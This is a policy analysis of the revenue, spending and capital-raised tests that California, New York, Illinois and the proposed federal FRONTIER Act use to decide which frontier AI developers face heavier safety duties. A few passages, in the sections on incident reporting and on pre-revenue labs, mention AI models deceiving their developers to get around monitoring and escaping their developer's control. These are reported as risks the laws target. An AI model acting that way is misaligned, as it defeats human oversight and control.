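# Capital raised and compute commitments as tests of which AI developers to regulate

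## Why look beyond revenue to decide which AI labs to regulate?

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois each have one, and the American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements. Each law places light duties on anyone who trains a model above a certain scale and heavy duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

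Revenue is a familiar measure of company size, but it works poorly for AI labs, which can spend heavily for years on investors' money before they sell anything. A regulator who wanted to cover such a lab could instead count the capital it has raised, the chips it has bought or the cloud computing it has contracted to use. Those measures also have faults, and the case for switching depends on whether those faults are less serious than revenue's.

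### The two-step test in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It first classifies models. Under the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer".

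A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore counts as large if its affiliates earn enough.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally relied on compute, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue threshold in March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law has the same two thresholds, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms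 that its more onerous requirements start only above $500 million in revenue. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The duties divide as follows, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

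| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report on releasing a model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
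| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement disclosing owners, and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Civil penalty for breaking these duties | Large only | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

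The basic transparency report includes only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also report the results of its catastrophic risk assessment of the model and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

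The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that California makes only "a large frontier developer" liable to a fine, even for failing to report an incident, although every frontier developer must report incidents. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law in all three states, but no attorney general can fine it under those clauses.

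According to the committee analysis, the bill has two tiers, divided by revenue, so that "better-resourced" developers face stricter transparency requirements and everyone else meets a baseline. An earlier version set the line at $100 million, and the sponsors raised it to $500 million while trying to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its exemptions for smaller companies because it thought they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear the burden.

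### A lab with $3 billion and no sales

A lab with no revenue could have raised $3 billion and spent $1.2 billion on development over three years. It would not be a small company in the sense used in Anthropic's letter, and it could easily afford an auditor.

The lab has no duties under any of the three laws until it starts a training run that it means to take past 10^26 operations. It then becomes a frontier developer and takes on the lighter duties. The heavier duties don't apply while its sales stay at zero, whether it raises $3 billion or $30 billion, because money from investors is not revenue. None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", but even if interest on unspent cash counted, 4% on the full $3 billion would come to only $120 million a year.

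The lab could move into the upper tier by starting to sell a product or by coming under the control of a company with large revenue. If it launched a product in January 2028 and took in $600 million by December, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, up to a year after the product reached the public. The revenue of an investor that supplies most of the $3 billion does not count unless the investor gains control of the lab.

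A lab subject only to the lighter duties owes even less if it releases nothing. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the laws define as making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A lab that uses its best model only in-house therefore does not have to publish one for that model. Only large developers must submit regular summaries of the risks from in-house use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the entry point to the state's reporting portal, frontier developers submit incidents there and large ones also submit the summaries.

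This result is awkward because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the summaries by saying that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. A lab with no product is the kind most likely to keep a powerful model in-house. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab is also barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, from silencing its safety staff.

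The findings in California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill should regulate according to the model's risk rather than the developer's size. They could cite the expert group whose recommendations the bill was meant to carry out, which had called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The group reasoned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and that a size test may cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

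The two-step test mostly removes the worry about huge firms, since a supermarket chain that experiments with AI will not pass 10^26 operations. The worry about small companies remains, and it applies to capital raised as well as to revenue, because a company with little of either could still train a dangerous model cheaply. Still, the experts were warning about customary business metrics that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and money spent on training AI is closer to those specifics than total sales are.

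### What a size test could measure

Part of the trouble with revenue is that it is a proxy. A size test could track what a lab intends to build, can afford to build, or has built.

Intention is the earliest of these to exist and the easiest to hide or exaggerate. It plays a small role in SB 53, which covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, but only once training has begun.

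What a developer has already achieved is the best evidence of danger, but it comes late. The threshold of 10^26 operations used in training is mostly a test of achievement, and it is becoming a weaker measure. Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, that developers keep getting more capability from the same computation. They can also distil a model, which means training a smaller one to reproduce much of a stronger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold may therefore miss some dangerous models while covering many ordinary ones.

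California's definition of a large frontier developer, which sets the upper tier, is meant to apply to "well-resourced frontier developers", according to the section of the state code quoted on the California Department of Technology's consultation page. Revenue is only indirect evidence of resources. A company with large sales can usually pay for compliance and big training runs, but a lab funded by investors can pay for both without any sales. Capital, chips and cloud contracts are more direct evidence. They cannot show that a lab has built anything dangerous, because a rich lab may fail or may work on something narrow. They are therefore plausible substitutes for the $500 million revenue threshold, but much weaker substitutes for the 10^26 training-compute threshold.

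The money also comes in different forms, and legislators have to choose which to count. Capital raised to date is a running total, so it never falls, however much a lab spends or wastes. The hypothetical lab has at most $1.8 billion of its investors' money left, but its total raised is still $3 billion.

Spending is a flow, so the result depends on the period over which the regulator counts it. If the lab spent its $1.2 billion evenly, at $400 million a year, it would never cross an annual line of $500 million. If it spent $100 million, then $300 million, then $800 million, it would cross in the third year with the same total. A line of $1 billion over three years would cover it either way. (A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, puts capital raised and annual research spending side by side in one list of size tests.)

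A contract for future compute may be the earliest firm evidence that a lab plans something big, since a developer has to secure chips before it can use them. But the contract may be conditional, run for many years, or fall through. The same dollar can also appear as capital when an investor pays it in, as a commitment when the lab signs with a cloud company, and as spending when the cloud company bills the lab. A test that added these together would count that dollar three times.

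### California's criteria for a better definition

California's legislature has already written down much of what a good definition should achieve. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, aligning with a federal definition where that suits the purposes of the act, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also weigh three properties of the definitions themselves:

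- how early a developer can tell that it falls under the definition, ideally before it trains or deploys a model;
- how simple the determination is;
- how far people other than the developer can verify it.

These criteria closely match determination time, measurability and external verifiability, the terms used in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. According to the report, timing matters because a developer that knows its status in advance can prepare, and because some duties make no sense after the fact. A company cannot follow rules on training data, for example, if it learns only after release that the rules applied. Outside verification matters because firms that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not. The report calls this null compliance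 and takes its example from research by Wright and colleagues (2024) on an earlier AI policy in New York.

That list omits accuracy, though the aim of reaching well-resourced developers implies it. A test can fail by leaving out a lab that has ample resources (a false negative) or by including one that does not (a false positive). The hypothetical lab is a false negative under the present rule. A reseller with $600 million in gross revenue and almost no profit would be a false positive if it trained one model just over the compute threshold.

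Revenue does fairly well on the other criteria. It is a single number that companies already calculate. Because the law counts the previous calendar year, a developer knows roughly where it stands each January, before it commits to that year's training runs. Outsiders can find a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but they mostly cannot find a private lab's, and most labs without sales are private. An indicator that covered the hypothetical lab but required extensive forensic accounting to apply would be a poor replacement for revenue.

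The criteria also conflict with each other. A lab's plans exist long before its models do, but an outsider can hardly check them. A finished model is much better evidence, but by then it is too late to impose duties on its training.

The Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the due date but no filing. The department stopped taking public input at the start of June and reserved the right to publish the responses with respondents' names. As of early December 2026, neither the report nor the responses appear to be public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices California still faces in carrying out the law.

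Other changes may overtake the department's advice. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises separate recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November 2026. They include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a bill from the attorney general and a state senator to slow AI development and better manage its risks. Standards for all AI companies would matter a great deal to a lab with no sales, because they would apply regardless of revenue. For now, though, these are proposals. The department can only recommend new definitions, and the $500 million threshold stays in place until the legislature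 changes it.

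## Have lawmakers already tried to count spending instead?

Lawmakers have written spending tests for AI developers at least three times since 2024. California's legislature passed one, and the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one and replaced it with a revenue test about three months later. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which counts three years of AI spending but also includes a revenue test, so a lab with no sales would still avoid the heavier duties.

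No regulator has enforced any of these tests, so there is no record of how they work in practice. The drafts are still useful because writing them meant deciding what counts as spending, over what period to count it, and whether spending alone is enough.

### From the cost of a model to the sales of a company

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, attached its duties to individual models. In its final form, it covered a model if the training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), critics had complained that computing would keep getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold of operations would eventually cover far more than frontier models. A late amendment added the $100 million test in response.

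Developers had to value the computing at average cloud prices when training began, so it made no difference whether they owned their chips or rented them. But the same training run could be covered one year and not the next if cloud prices fell. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 takes about 69 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1.40, the run costs $97 million and the bill doesn't cover an equally capable model.

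A per-model test also doesn't count the developer's total spending. A lab could spend $1.8 billion training twenty models at $90 million each and never have a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, moved the spending test from the model to the company. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The total added little in practice, because an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by definition, so a developer passed the company test as soon as it finished one. Twenty ordinary models that cost $90 million each would still not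 have counted toward the total. The total mattered mainly for distilled models, which counted as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million.

Even so, this test would have covered the hypothetical lab with $3 billion raised and no sales. Once the lab had trained a frontier model and put more than $100 million of its $1.2 billion in spending toward computing for that model, it would have had to meet all the requirements New York then set for large developers.

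New York dropped the test to match California's law, not because the test had failed. Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators to bring it into line with California's, and the March 2026 amendment replaced the compute-cost definition with California's revenue threshold. A company could then work out its status once and have the same answer in both states.

A law that relies only on a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover small firms if that much computing gets cheaper. California lawmakers tried two ways to avoid this. SB 1047 would have exempted models that were cheap to train, while SB 53 covers them but gives their developers lighter duties unless those developers have large revenues. In July 2025, Anthropic published a transparency proposal that suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. SB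 53 has a revenue test but no spending test.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for a spending test. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the argument. They think the law should regulate frontier AI companies rather than particular models, much as financial regulation often applies to banks rather than to each product a bank sells.

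Ball and Ramakrishnan argue partly that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing developers use to generate synthetic training data with other models, and the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint. If models learn continuously after release, all the computing used to run them might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold.

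Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that aren't tied to any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They argue that regulating models only once they show dangerous behaviour, the obvious alternative to using a proxy, would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

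Their sample statutory text defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities that match or exceed typical human cognition. The text has no revenue condition and no minimum number of operations. The authors present it as an illustration and suggest that legislators could change the amount, count only compute spending, or set separate thresholds for compute and for research as a whole, requiring a company to pass either one or both.

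Counting planned spending makes the law apply early. A lab that budgets $1.5 billion for 2028 is covered on 1 January, before it has spent any of that money. But outsiders can't see a private lab's budget, and budgets change. If the lab plans to spend $900 million but spends $1.5 billion, the law covers it when it revises its plan or, if it never admits to revising it, the following January.

The hypothetical lab would escape this version too, because it spent $1.2 billion over three years but never $1 billion in a single year. A lower threshold would cover the lab, so the problem is the suggested amount rather than the idea of counting spending.

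Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea depends on spending being a better proxy than training compute, and whether it is depends on what lawmakers fear. If they worry about whatever new abilities appear next, focusing on the biggest spenders makes sense, because those developers will probably reach them first. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and each spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build a frontier system. If lawmakers instead worry about a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help someone make a biological weapon, the cost of reaching it will fall and later developers will get there for much less than $1 billion. If automated research reduces the compute a dangerous model needs, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn it could, it would also reduce the spending needed.

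A company's spending is probably easier to measure than a model's compute. It includes the cost of failed training runs and synthetic data, and nobody has to decide which computing went into which model. Counting spending does create some new problems, since a company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips has to divide the cost between the two, but accountants already do this kind of work.

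Their claim that an entity-based threshold will need changing less often is harder to assess. The list of leading companies changes slowly, but the dollar amounts seem to change faster. SB 1047 used $100 million per model in 2024, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested $1 billion a year in 2025, and the top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion over three years. These numbers measure different things, so they don't form a clear trend, but a legislator who set a threshold in 2024 to cover only the biggest spenders would have had to change it by 2026.

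### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favours using revenue to decide which developers to regulate. It campaigns for startups, which it calls "Little Tech", and wants lawmakers to exempt them from duties designed for the largest companies. A spending test could cover a startup years before it sells anything. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it was an early investor in Safe Superintelligence, a lab that raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

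The interest doesn't make the position wrong, and there is a decent argument for it. Spending doesn't show how much money a startup has left. A spending test treats a lab that raised $1.2 billion and spent all of it the same as one that spent $1.2 billion and has another $1.8 billion in the bank, though only the second can easily hire auditors. Sales, by contrast, usually continue from one year to the next.

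But sales aren't spare cash either, and a lab that still spends $400 million a year on AI has some source of funding. Compliance would take up a tenth of that budget only if it cost $40 million a year, which is a lot for writing a safety framework, summarising risk assessments and paying for an audit.

Another possible premise is that companies with large revenue have more customers, so their mistakes reach more people. This is plausible for misuse by customers, but much less so for theft of a model or for a model that escapes its developer's control during in-house use, because neither requires any customers.

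A spending test would probably discourage labs near the threshold from investing in research. But a revenue test gives those labs a reason to delay selling and to keep their best models in-house.

The remaining objection is that spending is harder to measure than revenue. Revenue has settled accounting rules and "AI research and development" does not, so two honest companies with the same activities could report quite different amounts of spending. That is a good reason to define spending carefully, but a weak reason to think that a lab with $3 billion and no sales is small.

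### What the FRONTIER Act counts as spending

The first version of the federal bill had no spending test. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft required more than $50 million in gross revenue even for the basic category of "frontier developer", for which the states set no revenue minimum. Large frontier developers had to have more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report that ArcaMax syndicated.

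A lab with no sales would therefore have had no obligations under the draft, whatever models it trained. It might even have lost the light duties it has now, since the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but judged it in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) to be worse than nothing as written because it would have displaced so much state law.

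The gap was nicknamed the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that seemed to close it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), has three tiers, with duties at each (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

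| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations) | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report when deploying a model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
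| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines development expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI. These amounts count whether the company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises them. For example, a lab that buys $600 million of chips and spreads the cost over six years shows only $100 million a year in its accounts, but under the bill the full $600 million counts at once if the lab uses the chips for development.

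If a lab uses the same computers to develop models and to serve customers, it has to work out how much of their cost counts as development. The bill has no formula for the split, but its definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models, so that share presumably doesn't count. A promise to buy computing in future probably doesn't count either until the developer owes the money. A ten-year cloud contract would then be added to the total gradually, long after the lab had revealed its plans by signing it.

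The definition also covers spending on any kind of artificial intelligence. A carmaker's spending on driver assistance would count, but only if the carmaker had also trained a frontier model.

Both totals include affiliates' figures, but the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a lab directly. That is probably a drafting error, since the state laws cover direct control, but it could matter if a company with large revenue bought a lab with no revenue.

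### A three-year window, checked every month

The state laws determine a developer's status once a year, but under the FRONTIER Act, a developer adds up its revenue and spending for the previous 36 months on the first day of every month.

With the longer window, the hypothetical lab meets the $1 billion threshold no matter how unevenly it spent its $1.2 billion. A developer needs to average only about $333 million a year to qualify. Spending drops out of the total after three years, so a lab that stops doing frontier research eventually leaves the tier.

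With a monthly check, a lab qualifies as large sooner after it starts selling. Suppose the lab keeps spending at the same rate, launches a product in January 2028 and takes in $50 million a month. On 1 February its revenue is exactly $50 million, which is not "in excess of" the threshold. On 1 March its revenue is $100 million, and it becomes a large frontier developer. If the act has been in force long enough, the lab then has 90 days, until 30 May, to publish its framework and arrange an audit. Under the state laws, the same lab would not become large until January 2029.

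The bill closes part of the loophole by covering labs with small sales and enormous spending, and it covers them much sooner than the states do.

### Why the lab with no sales still escapes

A developer must pass both the spending test and the revenue test to count as a large frontier developer. The hypothetical lab passes only the spending test, so it would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $100 billion. The bill therefore closes the loophole for the basic duties but not for the heavier ones.

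The table compares how the tests apply to four companies. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and none has affiliates or plans to spend more.

| Company | Large under the state laws? | Covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales; $400 million a year on AI development | No | No | No |
| $20 million a year in sales; $400 million a year on AI development | No | No | Yes |
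| No sales; $2 billion a year on AI development | No | Yes | No |
| $600 million a year in sales; $150 million a year on AI development | Yes | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act does well on the last company, which sells a lot but does fairly little AI development. Its worst result is the third, where a company that spends $6 billion in three years has fewer duties than one that spends $1.2 billion and sells $60 million of software.

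The $50 million revenue condition does only one thing: it removes from the large tier companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years while selling $50 million or less. Almost by definition, these are pre-revenue labs. A few might be charities or publicly funded research projects, which Congress could exempt by name. If the sponsors deleted the revenue condition and kept the spending one, the first three companies in the table would be large and the fourth would not.

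Replacing "both" with "either" would be a worse fix. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in sales over three years would then count as large. That threshold averages less than $17 million a year, while the states' threshold is $500 million in one year.

The hypothetical lab might fall into the large tier by accident because the bill, like the state laws, doesn't define "gross revenues". Company accounts usually list interest separately from revenue, but federal tax rules for small businesses include it in "gross receipts". At 4%, the lab's unspent $1.8 billion earns $72 million a year. That is far below the states' threshold, but under a threshold of $50 million over three years, whether interest counts as revenue determines whether the lab needs a safety framework and an annual audit. Congress could settle this by adding a one-sentence definition.

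Even in the lowest tier, the lab faces stricter requirements than under the state laws. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists risk assessments as part of every frontier developer's transparency report, while the states require them only from large developers. The lab must report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), even if nobody is hurt. The summary does not limit the penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day to large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the lab's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including purely internal use.

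But a lab that keeps its model in-house would still publish no transparency report, framework or audit, and would not have to report the risks from internal use. The Secretary would have the power to stop it, but few routine ways of learning when to use that power.

### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could by regulation raise, but not lower, the thresholds for the number of operations, revenue and spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

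Raising a threshold makes sense when inflation or cheaper hardware has made it too easy to cross. But under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must also aim for thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing and less money. If that were the main change, the Under Secretary would need to lower the thresholds, which the text does not allow. The text also provides no way to reverse a mistaken increase.

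The Under Secretary could not remove the $50 million revenue condition either. If a lab with no sales became the leading developer in the country, only Congress could move it into the large tier. States could not step in, because the July bill would bar them from imposing new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

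### The bills of November and December 2026

Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a new section-by-section summary, with the full text to follow. Three House members announced their own plan the same day in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their plan became a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

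*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills by the powers they would create, not their size tests. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The change on state laws makes a gap in federal coverage less serious than it was in July, because a state could still impose heavier duties on a lab that the federal tiers missed.

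For a lab with no sales, the event that triggers a duty may matter as much as the developer's size. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a lab that releases nothing would never need approval, even if the bill had no revenue test. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. A lab with no product takes its main risks when it deploys models internally. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. Those powers would suit a pre-revenue lab well, but they would not apply to one if the coverage definition kept the July bill's paired tests.

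## How well does capital raised pick out frontier labs?

A test based on capital raised would cover the kind of lab that a revenue test misses. The hypothetical lab with $3 billion and no sales would meet a threshold of $500 million or $1 billion as soon as its investors had paid in that much. A regulator could also apply this test more easily than a spending test, because a private lab's spending is in its own books, while large funding rounds usually become public.

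Applying a capital test to twelve real companies gives a rough idea of how well it works. It misclassifies about as many of them as the $500 million revenue test does, but mostly different ones.

### Twelve companies in late 2026

Lawmakers would first have to define "capital raised". Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database on leading developers, includes sales of new shares, debt, and large secondary sales, in which employees or early investors sell shares they already own. A secondary sale brings the company no money, so a regulator measuring resources should leave it out. This can be hard to do from headlines. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that existing shareholders would sell some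 of the shares and that the company would receive nothing from those sales.

Such details don't affect the result for the largest labs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic raised before its flotation at $141 billion. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in a single round (Deutscher, November 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

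Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia invested about $5 billion and predicts that SSI will pay it back by buying Nvidia's processors. It is unclear whether the $7 billion includes Nvidia's investment. If it does, SSI's total would fall to about $2 billion under a rule that excluded that investment.

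The table counts money from outside investors in closed rounds. Several figures date from 2025 and are best read as minimums. The last column is deliberately broader than the legal definition of a frontier developer, since it includes labs that exist to train large general-purpose models but may not have passed 10^26 operations.

| Company | Capital raised | Annual revenue | Trains large general-purpose models? |
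|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Far above $5 billion | At least $13 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | $141 billion before its flotation | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral | About €2 billion by September 2025 | Unclear | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | More than $7 billion | None | Yes, but none released by late August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | At least $2 billion | Undisclosed, probably small | Yes |
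| Reflection AI | At least $2 billion by October 2025 | Little | Yes, by stated aim |
| Google DeepMind | None since Google bought it | Parent earns hundreds of billions | Yes |
| Meta's AI division | None of its own | Parent earns hundreds of billions | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None reported up to the end of 2025 | Unclear | Yes |
| Databricks (data software) | At least $12 billion | Billions | Mostly offers other developers' models |
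| Perplexity (AI search) | About $1.5 billion by late 2025 | Below $500 million in 2025 | Mostly builds on other developers' models |
| Figure AI (humanoid robots) | More than $1 billion by September 2025 | Little | No |

Anthropic's revenue figure comes from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). OpenAI's is the annual rate the company had reached by August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Mistral's total comes from Altss, an investor-research firm, and Databricks' comes from the funding tracker aifunding.me.

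### Counting the mistakes

A company is wrongly covered if it passes the test without training large general-purpose models, and wrongly missed if it trains them but fails the test. The revenue row counts affiliates' sales, as the state laws do.

| Test | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital above $500 million | 3 (Databricks, Perplexity, Figure AI) | 3 (Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek) | 6 |
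| Capital above $1 billion | The same 3 | The same 3 | 6 |
| Capital above $5 billion | 1 (Databricks) | 6 (those 3, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI) | 7 |
| Revenue above $500 million | 1 (Databricks) | 3 to 5 (Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI; perhaps Mistral and DeepSeek) | 4 to 6 |

The two lower thresholds give the same result because no company in the sample has raised between $500 million and $1 billion. But a threshold of exactly $1 billion would be hard to apply, because many new labs raise about that much, and a small dispute about what counts as capital could decide whether they are regulated. aifunding.me's *Top LLM and Foundation Model Startups in 2026* lists AMI Labs at $1.03 billion and World Labs at $1 billion. A third lab raised $1 billion in nine months, and *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes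 it as having no product.

The $5 billion line is the most sensitive to rounds that are still open. In September most outlets reported that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was raising $1 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, pointed out that The Information, which broke the story, had since changed the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion. The first figure would bring the lab's total to about $3 billion, and the second to at least $7 billion. On 6 November the lab was still preparing a $5 billion round, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026* (2026) reports that Mistral was raising $3.5 billion in June. If both rounds close in full, the number of mistakes at $5 billion falls from seven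 to five.

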